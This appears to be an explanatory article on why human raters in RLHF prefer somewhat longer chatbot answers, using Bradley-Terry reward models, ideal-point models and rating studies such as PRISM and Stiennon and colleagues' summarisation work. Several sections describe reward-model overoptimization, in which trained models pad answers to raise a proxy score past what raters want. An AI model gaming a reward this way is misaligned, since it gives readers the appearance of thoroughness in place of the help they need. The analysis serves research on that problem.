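# Length preference in human feedback: a sound preference for somewhat longer answers and its failure under strong optimization

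## Human ratings, reward models and longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. It became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, and is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and says that RLHF mostly shapes style.

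People who compare two chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one, and models trained on their choices tend to write longer answers than before. Researchers disagree about whether this preference is a mistake and how much of the extra length it explains.

### From one choice to a trained model

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Suppose it writes two answers to a question about how to repot a houseplant, one of 60 words and one of 110, and the longer one also explains what size of pot to buy. A rater reads both and picks the longer. The dataset records the question, both answers and the rater's choice, but not whether the rater chose the longer answer for its advice about the pot or simply because it looked more careful.

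*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, the model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is quicker than comparing answers in pairs, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to work out from the wording what a stranger wanted, and they usually had no need for the answer themselves.

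The next step turns the choices into a score. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer and fit a new one that returns a single number for any prompt and answer. This is the reward model. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. To do this, they minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs. Lambert points out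 that only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the formula as a modelling assumption. It is a strong assumption because it gives every answer to a prompt a single hidden value, which raters' choices reveal with some noise. When raters want different things, the fitted score is something like an average of their preferences.

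The formula has no term for length, but the scores can still depend on it. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs, and the two answers in each pair differ by 50 words. If the score rose linearly with length, a lead of about 0.4 for 50 extra words would fit these choices. An answer with 500 extra words would then lead by about 4, which the formula converts into a 98% chance of being preferred, although no rater compared answers that differed so much in length. Real reward models are large networks whose scores need not rise linearly with length, but they too must score answers unlike any the raters saw.

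Once the reward model exists, its score becomes the quantity to maximize. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the raters want. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), as did much of the early research on length.

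Either method can push too hard on an imperfect score. Overoptimization is the point at which the proxy reward goes on rising while the quality that it stands for falls. To guard against it, Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. In its basic form the quantity to maximize is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the model in training gives to that answer and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL distance (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence), measured in units called nats. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its start. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook Lambert still lists a restraint on this distance as the one that most RLHF implementations use.

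Best-of-n also has a KL distance from the starting model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which depends only on n. The distance is about 1.8 nats when choosing among 16 answers and about 6 when choosing among 1,000. Both n and $\beta$ limit how far the answers may drift overall, but neither sets a length.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh choices on the newly trained model's answers and fitting a new reward model to those choices. In the InstructGPT work, though, most comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, the step that could lengthen answers.

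*A Long Way To Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) observes that the vast majority of recent work on training for helpfulness reports longer outputs afterwards. In the paper's own test with human-labelled answers to web questions, the mean length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Lambert gives an example from Tülu 3, an open model. Asked what RLHF is, the version trained only on example answers writes four paragraphs. After training on preferences, it writes an introduction, a numbered list of five points, and further lists of applications and challenges, though Lambert judges the information to be similar. The answer grew even though the developers had used a training method with a built-in control on length.

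The preference for length in the raters' choices can be much smaller than that. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a set of human preferences in which the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, describes RLHF as dramatically amplifying a slight skew towards length that was already in the data. The two gaps measure different things. A difference in averages combines pairs where the longer answer won with pairs where it lost, and it does not show what length the raters would have liked best. Still, a gap of under 2% does not suggest that they wanted answers twice as long.

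### Three readings of the taste for length

The harshest reading of the preference for longer answers treats it as an error. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. They write that this correlation "contradicts human intent", since length alone should not settle whether an answer is helpful or harmless. They treat length as a confounder, a feature that correlates with quality in the data and that the reward model learns as a shortcut. They also expect annotators to lean towards longer text. Their criticism therefore applies to both the reward model and the annotators whose choices it fits, but it is more convincing against the reward model. Annotators may be right to give length some weight, even if it should not decide the matter alone.

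*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, in comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer and preference was associated with lower scores on safety criteria. The paper describes a "verbosity bias". This evidence against the raters' choices is harder to dismiss because the choices do badly by an outside standard. It does not quite show that the preference for length is at fault, however, because a reader can be right to want a fuller explanation of a symptom and still fail to notice that the explanation omits a warning.

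*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a narrower definition of error. Under its standard, wordiness alone should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, but the model need not be indifferent to length in every case. The paper tests this with school mathematics problems, where a writer can shorten or stretch a correct answer without making it wrong. It also cites earlier findings that a mere spurious correlation does not explain length bias well, and that techniques for removing the bias often overcorrect.

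The preference for longer answers could instead be legitimate. Singhal and colleagues allow that raters "may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs", but they don't defend this possibility, and most of their paper is about how much of RLHF's apparent gain comes from length. Lambert goes further, arguing that average users often like longer, complete answers better than terse ones. His example is Starling Beta, an open model from 2024 whose answers grew longer during training, in a way he thinks helped the raters. It rose ten places on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. This argument is somewhat circular, because more votes for longer answers can't show that people are right to vote for them. Lambert also notes that longer answers can *feel* more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly.

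Better support would come from signs that the preference follows what people separately say they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report that people who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings.

The third reading, a middle position, is that raters are right to want somewhat longer answers than they see, but that training against a model of their choices can push length beyond what they would still want. OpenAI (2022) came close to this view in the post that launched ChatGPT, which admitted that the model was often too wordy and attributed this to trainers' preference for "longer answers that look more comprehensive" and to overoptimization. But OpenAI listed the trainers' preference as a bias in the data, and the word "look" suggests that the longer answers may only have seemed more comprehensive. Its account shares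 the middle position's mechanism but, like the error reading, treats the raters' preference as a mistake.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its hypothetical example, longer answers are always better within the range on which the reward model trained, so the model learns to score longer answers higher without limit. Beyond that range, extra length stops improving the answer. The raters judged the answers in front of them correctly, and the error comes from extending the pattern to answers they never saw.

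This is not a full statement of the position, for two reasons. First, in the illustration length stops helping, which is weaker than length doing harm. Gao and colleagues add only in a footnote that they had observed trained models producing very long answers where a short one would have been preferred. Second, a page later they use length again to illustrate a different form of Goodhart's law. There, longer answers are better only because informative answers happen to be long, so selecting for length never improves answers, even slightly. That case is another form of the error reading, with the error in the reward model. Both cases are compatible with raters who choose the longer answer somewhat more often than not.

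### The middle position as four premises

The position combines several claims that are easier to test separately. In the earlier houseplant example, the rater might have liked an answer of about 200 words best.

1. *At the lengths raters see, wanting more is largely sound.* The choice of 110 words over 60 reflects something that a reader can use, such as the size of the pot. Some choices may be careless, provided that carelessness does not account for most of the pattern.
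2. *The preference turns down at some greater length.* Beyond 200 words, the rater likes the answer less as it grows. A preference that merely levelled off would not be enough, because the rater would then have no complaint about 600 words.
3. *The reward model does not learn that turn.* Its score goes on rising at 300 words and at 400, perhaps because the raters compared few answers of that length.
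4. *Training goes past the turn.* The finished model writes 400 words where 200 would have served better.

The first two premises are about people, the third is about a fitted function, and the fourth is about one training run, so evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. If the first is false, the error reading is right and even a small increase in length is suspect. If the first is true but the second is false, a long-winded model is giving raters what they want, or at least something they don't mind. If the third is false, the reward model gives its highest scores to answers of about 200 words, and harder training only brings the trained model's answers closer to that length.

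The fourth can be false even if the other three are true. A small n or a large $\beta$ may keep answers at 150 words. The reward model is still just as wrong about 400-word answers, but users never see the effect of that error. Raters would also still prefer slightly longer answers.

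## What it means to prefer more length at the margin, and to endorse a length

The first two premises concern the same rater judging answers of different lengths. She can want a 200-word answer to be longer and a 600-word answer to be shorter without contradicting herself, and her choices at 200 words are poor evidence of what she would choose at 600.

### A slope at the lengths on show

A rater's *marginal preference* is her preference between the current answer and a slightly longer one. Her *best length* for a question is the length past which she likes longer answers less. On a graph of how much she values an answer against its length, the marginal preference is the slope at the current answer's length, and the best length is where the curve peaks.

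Take a rater who asks how to choose between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage. Let her value for an answer of $L$ words be

$$u(L) = -\left(\frac{L-400}{200}\right)^2$$

Her best length is 400 words, where the value reaches its maximum of 0. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have values of -2.25, -1 and -0.25. Answers of 600 and 800 words have values of -1 and -4.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these values into percentages. She picks 200 words over 100 in 78% of choices and 300 over 200 in 68%. She usually rejects the longer answer when it is far enough past the peak, picking 600 words over 400 in only 27% of choices and 800 over 200 in only 5%.

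Now suppose that a developer collects her choices among answers of 100 to 300 words. The longer answer usually wins, whichever two lengths the developer compares, and the exceptions are due to chance. "Raters prefer the longer answer" accurately describes these data, but it describes only a trend between 100 and 300 words and doesn't identify a best length. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, reports this kind of finding, that length predicts preference.

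The slope also falls as answers get longer. An answer with 50 extra words beats the original 67% of the time when the original has 100 words, 61% at 200, 55% at 300 and 48% at 400. The 61% is close to the 60% in the earlier example of a score that rises in a straight line. In that example, an answer with 500 extra words had a 98% chance of winning, but this rater would pick 700 words over 200 only 22% of the time.

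Her ideal length is 400 words. She picks a 600-word answer over a 100-word one in 78% of choices because 600 is closer to that ideal, so her choice doesn't show that she would accept an answer longer than 600 words. If the answers were spread evenly between 200 and 600 words, the longer one would win half the time, and length would have no correlation with how much she liked an answer, even though she would still prefer 400 words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the correlation between human preference and length is zero, but people might care a great deal about length even if it were.

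### The ideal-point model

The mortgage example follows a model of choice that the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed around 1950. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his colleague, explains that the model places people and options in a common space. Each person's location is their *ideal point*, the one they like best, and they prefer whichever option is closer to it. Tversky contrasts attributes such as money, where it is natural to assume that everyone wants more, with attributes such as temperature, where people prefer different intermediate levels. The middle position treats length as more like temperature than money.

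Tversky illustrates the model with voters and candidates on a line from left to right. A voter who stands to the left of every candidate ranks them from left to right. Similarly, a rater whose best length is greater than that of every answer she sees ranks the answers from longest to shortest, as would someone who always prefers a longer answer. Their rankings could differ only if they were shown longer answers.

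*As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies how to locate a person's ideal point from paired comparisons. If she always picks the option closer to her ideal, each choice reveals only which side of the pair's midpoint her ideal is on. A rater who picks 300 words over 200 has a best length above 250. Finding an upper limit requires a pair whose midpoint is above her best length. If she picks 300 words over 600, for example, her best length is below 450. Answers of 100 to 300 words can't supply such a pair for a rater who likes 400 words best. Massimino and Davenport's mathematical results for randomly generated options show a related problem. If the options cluster too tightly, nobody can accurately estimate how far the ideal point is from the centre of the cluster.

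Real raters are less consistent than this, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows for their inconsistency. The two models fit together easily. Schönemann and Wang (1972), in *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data*, combined features of both half a century before ChatGPT. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, bring the ideal-point model to the training of language models. In their account, the chance that one answer wins depends on the difference between the two answers' squared distances from the ideal point. With the logistic function as the link between distances and choices, the mortgage example becomes

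$$P(L_1 \text{ preferred to } L_2) = \sigma\left(\left(\frac{L_2-400}{200}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{L_1-400}{200}\right)^2\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $u(L)$ as the score. It therefore allows a best length but does not guarantee one.

### A peak or a plateau

A preference is *single-peaked* if it rises to a best length and falls after it. Economists and students of voting often use a weaker definition. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025) requires only that value never fall before the peak and never rise after it, so a curve that goes flat also qualifies. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. Even a curve that rises forever meets that definition, so the premise that preferences turn down could hardly be false under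 it. The middle position needs the stricter definition because it depends on preference actually falling after the peak.

A rater can have a best length even if her approval falls beyond it at a different rate than it rose before it. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), which studies how people compare ways of dividing a budget, separates two conditions. The weaker is that people like a budget less as it moves away from their ideal in any given direction. The stronger is that they always prefer whichever of two budgets is closer to their ideal, even if one spends too much on something and the other too little. The mortgage rater meets the stronger condition, so she is indifferent between 200 and 600 words. A real rater might mind 200 missing words far more than 200 extra ones and still have a best length.

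Some readers may not have a single best length. Someone might want either a one-line recommendation or a full guide, and dislike everything in between. Coombs's model rules out this pattern on a single dimension because, as Tversky explains, no point on a line is closer to both ends than to the middle.

The most important alternative to a peak is *saturation*, in which the preference flattens with length but never falls. At short lengths the two can look the same. Consider a second rater with the value

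$$s(L) = -5.21 \times 0.6^{L/100}$$

Suppose a reader gets 60% as much value from each extra 100 words as from the previous 100. She always prefers the longer answer, but a 100-word difference matters less to her as the answers get longer.

| Choice | Single-peaked rater, $u(L)$ | Saturating rater, $s(L)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words over 100 | 78% | 78% |
| 300 words over 200 | 68% | 68% |
| 600 words over 400 | 27% | 61% |
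| 800 words over 200 | 5% | 86% |

Between 100 and 300 words the two raters choose almost identically, but past 400 they disagree about which answer is better. We therefore can't tell whether a rater has a best length just because her preference for more words weakens at short lengths. Fitting a parabola to the saturating rater's choices among 100, 200 and 300 words would give a best length of 400, although she has no best length.

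Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, warn economists about a similar error. Researchers looking for a hump usually fit a curve with a squared term and check that the term is statistically significant and the turning point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum show that a relationship that curves but never changes direction can pass this check. They instead require the slope to be clearly positive at the low end of the observed range and clearly negative at the high end. In their example, which relates national income to inequality, the squared term is comfortably significant, with a t-value of 2.89, but the downward slope at high incomes has a t-value of only 1.85, which just passes their test.

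On the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn counts this test among those that still rely on a fitted parabola. According to the documentation of the *twolines* software, his alternative fits a separate line on each side of a break and requires the two slopes to have opposite signs and be individually significant. Under either standard, evidence for a best length has to include answers longer than that length.

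### Information, padding and the reader's time

Length is an odd thing to want for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether they intend to make a fire or build a shelter. An extra 100 words might show the mortgage rater how her monthly payments would change if interest rates rose by two points, or they might restate her question and remind her that everyone's circumstances differ. Either would take her time to read, but the second would be *padding*, which carries no information the reader needs.

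The curve $u(L)$ combines the value of the information with the effort of reading it, so it describes her response to one way of making answers longer. It fits a writer who puts the most useful points first, then less useful ones, then padding. A better writer might produce a 600-word answer that she would pick over the 400-word one, and her best length would then be higher even though her needs had not changed.

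According to Tversky, Coombs saw most choices as conflicts between a benefit and a drawback, and proposed that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". With the mathematician George Avrunin, he showed how these two assumptions produce single-peaked preferences. For a chatbot's answer, the benefit is mostly information, which satiates once the reader knows enough to decide. The drawback is the time she spends reading, and it may escalate if she has to hunt through a long answer for the sentence she needs.

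A peak can appear even if the burden of reading each extra word stays constant. If $s(L)$ is the value of the information alone, and we subtract 0.2 for every 100 words the rater reads, the combined curve peaks at about 500 words and then falls. For a preference to saturate without falling, extra text must take the reader almost no effort. That is plausible for someone who skims two answers and picks one, but less so for someone who has to find and use the advice.

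*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of unnecessary text for the reader, including extra reading and scrolling, and a loss of trust when the task was simple. It also describes earlier work by Hu and colleagues, who divided an answer's win rate into its desirability apart from length and the amount of information it carries, which grows with length. They argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. However, their judges were language models, and the division has no separate term for the reader's time.

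### One best length for everyone

The best length also depends on the question. Borisov and colleagues built a test of 304 prompts that need only a short answer, such as a request for a country's capital or for a one-line computer command. For each prompt they wrote a *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They counted how many characters longer than this a chatbot's answer was.

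That count differs from the excess over a reader's best length, because Borisov and colleagues describe their short answers as the minimum needed, not the best possible. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia might like to learn, in half a sentence, why it isn't Sydney. For the mortgage question, the gap between the shortest sufficient answer and the best one could be hundreds of words. People do not always agree even on the minimal answer. Borisov and colleagues revised or dropped prompts when their reviewers kept disagreeing about it.

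People also want different lengths for the same question. *LikeBench* (2025) tests chatbots with invented users, some of whom always want brief, moderate or elaborate answers, while others match the length of whatever the other speaker writes. The designers chose these categories, which do not show how many real people fit each. The PAL framework of Chen and colleagues allows for such differences by giving each user a separate ideal point, which is fixed in one version and varies with the prompt in another. To keep this manageable, it treats each user as a weighted mixture of a few shared types.

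A model of the average rater can't do this. Suppose half the raters like 200 words best and the other half like 800 best, with curves otherwise shaped like $u(L)$. The average of their curves peaks at 500 words. Their pooled choices also favor 500 words, which wins 55% of choices against 200 words and 55% against 800. Yet 500 words is 300 words away from every rater's preferred length, and each rater values it at -2.25, as low as the mortgage rater values a 100-word answer.

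Averages over questions have the same weakness. If a chatbot writes 300 words about both the Australian capital and the mortgage, its average length may look reasonable even though the first answer is far too long and the second is somewhat short. Anyone who claims that training has pushed answers past the best length therefore needs to say which questions and readers they mean.

### Two tests of endorsement

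Raters can "endorse" a length in two different senses, and the strength of the middle position depends on which is meant.

Under the *comparison test*, raters endorse a length if they still choose it when they see a shorter answer beside it. The result depends on the shorter answer. The mortgage rater usually picks 600 words over 100, but this doesn't show that she endorses 600, because she would reject it next to 400. A careful version of the test would compare a length with a range of shorter ones, written in the same way. Under that version, a single-peaked rater endorses exactly the lengths up to her best one, and a saturating rater endorses any length.

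This test gives the *strict version* of the middle position, in which the raters' own choices favor longer answers only up to a point. They prefer 300 words to 200, but they also prefer 400 words to 600. When a trained model writes 600 words, the raters whose choices trained it would pick a shorter answer. Researchers can check this with ordinary ratings, as long as those ratings cover long answers.

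Under the *reflection test*, raters endorse a length if they still approve of it after using the answer or when someone asks them about the length. Researchers who test food and drink often use a five-point scale that would suit this question, running from "much too little" to "much too much" with "just about right" in the middle.

This test gives the *looser version* of the position, in which raters may keep choosing longer answers even as their considered judgement of those answers falls. *RLHS* (2025) offers some theoretical support for preferring later judgements. It describes ordinary RLHF as the extreme case in which raters see none of what happens after an answer. It proves that the more of the consequences raters see, the closer their feedback comes to what they would give if they saw everything. The proof assumes that raters choose noisily but sensibly, and it concerns consequences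 in general, not length specifically.

Asking people whether an answer was too long is less reliable than letting them use it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A rater who can't tell which text she preferred may not be able to judge reliably whether it was too long, and may approve of whatever she believes she chose. This result doesn't rule out the reflection test, but it is a reason to prefer versions in which the reader has had to use the answer.

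The two versions differ when raters keep picking a padded answer. Suppose the mortgage rater sees a 400-word answer and another that gives the same advice plus 200 words that restate her question, recommend speaking to an adviser and summarise what she has just read. She compares them quickly, and the longer one looks more thorough. Let these quick choices follow the saturating curve $s(L)$, so that she picks the padded answer 61% of the time. That evening she uses the padded answer to compare two offers from her bank and has to search through it for the one paragraph about early repayment. When asked about its length afterwards, she says it was too long. Her later judgement follows $u(L)$, which is much lower at 600 words than at 400.

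The strict version of the position is false in her case, because she endorses the 600-word answer by the comparison test and the model therefore gave her what she chooses. She doesn't endorse that answer by the reflection test, so her case doesn't refute the looser version.

The looser version shifts some of the blame from training to the ratings. A reward model that scores the padded answer above the shorter one has predicted her choices correctly, and training to raise that score then produces more padded answers. If the developer collected thousands more of her quick comparisons at 400 and 600 words, they would only strengthen the reward model's prediction that she prefers 600. Under the strict version, the same comparisons would have shown that she prefers 400.

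This brings the looser version closer to the view that the taste for length is an error. If looking thorough is enough to make her choose the 600-word answer, it may also explain why she picked 300 words over 200. Someone who defends the looser version needs a reason to trust her choice of 300 words but not her choice of 600. One possible reason is that between 200 and 300 words, an answer that looks more thorough may usually contain more advice, so a quick reader who judges by appearance will mostly be right. Between 400 and 600 words, the longer answer looks more thorough but contains no more advice, so the same habit misleads her.

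That explanation is plausible, but a defender can't count quick choices as good evidence that raters want 300 words and then dismiss quick choices that favour 600. If considered judgement is the standard, raters must also approve of the move from 200 to 300 words after they have used the answers. Some of them may then want more than they chose at first. For example, a borrower who picked the 200-word answer and later paid a fee it didn't mention would have been better off with the longer one.

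## Is the preference for a somewhat longer answer genuine?

The middle position rests on the claim that raters who want longer answers than the ones they see are mostly right to want them. It is easy to show that raters choose longer answers, but much harder to show that they do so for the added content rather than because longer answers look more thorough.

### Ratings of short answers

The most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots from late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four language models answered it, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. These raters judged answers to their own questions, which the InstructGPT contractors usually did not. The median answer was short, at 57 words, so PRISM covers lengths at which more text should help if the middle position is right.

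In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers and the ratings that 1,396 participants gave them. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not create a correlation. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

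The first three terms adjust for the conversation, the language model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Each $x_k$ is one of twelve features of the text, and $\beta_k$ is the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. Length had the strongest association, at 5.56 points, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.69. The coefficient for the language of refusals and disclaimers was −2.14.

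An advantage of 5.56 points is noticeable but rarely decisive, since ratings in a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The twelve features, the model and the position together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations, so the raters weren't judging by length alone.

Some of the association could still come from weak models that write short, poor answers, because adjusting for the model removes average differences between models but not a model's weakness on a particular topic. Later in the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, which is a cleaner comparison. In these pairs, one standard deviation of length went with 1.84 more points, a third of the original figure. The weight on relevance fell just as steeply, from 3.69 to 1.12, so the drop is not specific to length. Raters probably have less reason to prefer either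 answer when both come from the same model.

These numbers can't show which length is best. Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so in their model doubling an answer's length adds the same number of points however long the answer already is. PRISM also capped answer length, and 12.9% of its answers stop mid-sentence because they reached the cap. The models in PRISM are about three years old, and their short answers may have left out essential points more often than a current model's would.

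### People who asked for more

Participants also wrote short comments on their conversations, which help show whether they had thought about wanting longer answers or were choosing them out of careless habit. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to search the comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". They found at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and at least one request for shorter answers from 7%. They also found that 32% praised detail at least once, while 12% praised brevity.

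Judging by a sample of comments read by an independent coder, the rules caught only about 18% of the requests for longer answers and 22% of those for shorter ones, so the true percentages of both kinds of request are higher. The 18% and 22% estimates have wide margins of error, so the real imbalance could be smaller or larger than 24 to 7.

The rules counted complaints that an answer was vague, generic or superficial as requests for length, along with calls for more depth or examples. The participants who made these comments were mostly asking for more information, which takes more words to convey.

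Participants' requests in their other conversations also predicted how much weight they gave to length. On the fitted line, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero (5.56 minus 6.16). Hardly anyone can have been that consistent, so the calculation only illustrates the strength of the relationship. The relationship was weaker but still present when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it can't be explained only by participants justifying ratings they had already given. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no detectable relationship with the weight given to length in that conversation's ratings.

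The weight on length also varied with the question. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Raters who want fuller answers to questions that need them would produce this pattern, while a general fondness for long text would more likely be equally strong for all questions.

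Raters differed from one another too. When Chen and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to a common spread, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred the shorter answer, other things being equal. But the estimate depends on the statistical method, and a less demanding one couldn't rule out that everyone gave length the same weight.

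In an older experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To test their reward models, they asked labelers to improve existing summaries, and the labelers could change the length. Other labelers then compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. The overall figure was 85.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the edits added length.

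People who set out to improve a very short text usually lengthened it, and a colleague with no stake in the edit usually agreed that it was better. The labelers also preferred most of the shortened versions, which they would have rejected if they merely liked longer text. The remaining gap of 12 points could come from a preference for length itself, or the additions may have improved the summaries more than the cuts did. The experiment is strong evidence for the premise in its own setting, but that setting is favourable because a summary of a few dozen words is more likely to leave something out than to include too much.

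### Extra words and extra information

If the preference is sound, raters should prefer longer answers for their content. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their chosen answers on several qualities, and length was the strongest correlate of how "factual and informative" they found an answer. The association was weak, with answers one standard deviation longer rated about 0.09 standard deviations higher on this quality.

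The question combined informativeness and factuality. A longer answer is likely to be more informative, but length doesn't make its claims true. Raters who found longer answers more informative were probably right, while those who found them more factual may have mistaken thoroughness for accuracy, and we can't tell from the ratings which judgment they made. Chen and colleagues also counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words as a rough measure of information density, which had almost no association with perceived factuality. This doesn't show that the raters were wrong, because a reader who wants to know more cares about the total amount of information as well as its density.

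Stiennon and colleagues asked their labelers to score summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary conveyed, correlated strongly with the overall score. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues also estimated how much the overall score rose with every 100 extra characters, separately for each source of summaries:

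| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score (1–7) | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion parameters | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| News sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
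| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The first three rows show models trained only on Reddit posts. The gain was positive for every source, including four that the table omits. It ranged from 0.30 to 1.28 points among sources whose summaries averaged under 200 characters, and from 0.14 to 0.37 among those whose summaries averaged 300 or more. The benefit seems to shrink as summaries grow, although the longer summaries also came from different sources.

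The last two rows surprised the researchers, because labelers clearly preferred the first three sentences of an article to the highlights that journalists had written for it. Most of the difference was associated with length. At a length of 314 characters, the estimated score for the opening sentences was 5.68 rather than 6.23, only slightly above the highlights' 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them the highlights had omitted a key point of the article, and in 10 they included information that the article didn't contain. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable. In these cases, labelers often had a good reason to choose the longer text that a measure of length alone would not capture. These were the most lopsided cases, though, so the same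 may not hold for the rest.

The labeling procedure also made careless choices less likely. Before comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post. Because they had to make some use of each summary before judging it, their choices are a rough version of the reflection test.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested their split between an answer's desirability and its information by experiment. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ depends on the sum of the two:

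$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer on grounds such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the instruction.

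They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and then compare them with its ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% meant no preference. In some trials they changed desirability while holding information mass roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. In other trials they did not try to change desirability and asked for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least often.

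On this evidence, length without new information doesn't help an answer win and may even hurt its chances. But GPT-4 doesn't always choose as people do. In one example from Hu and colleagues, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long answer and people chose a much shorter one. Pasting an answer three times is also much easier to notice than other padding, such as a paragraph that restates the question in new words. And entropy measures how unpredictable text is, not whether the reader needs it. The experiments suggest a plausible reason why longer answers might deserve to win, but they can't establish that human raters choose them for that reason.

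### What a correction for length removes

Another approach estimates how often an answer would win if both answers were equally long. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their labelers' choices, which has the form

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c \log \frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

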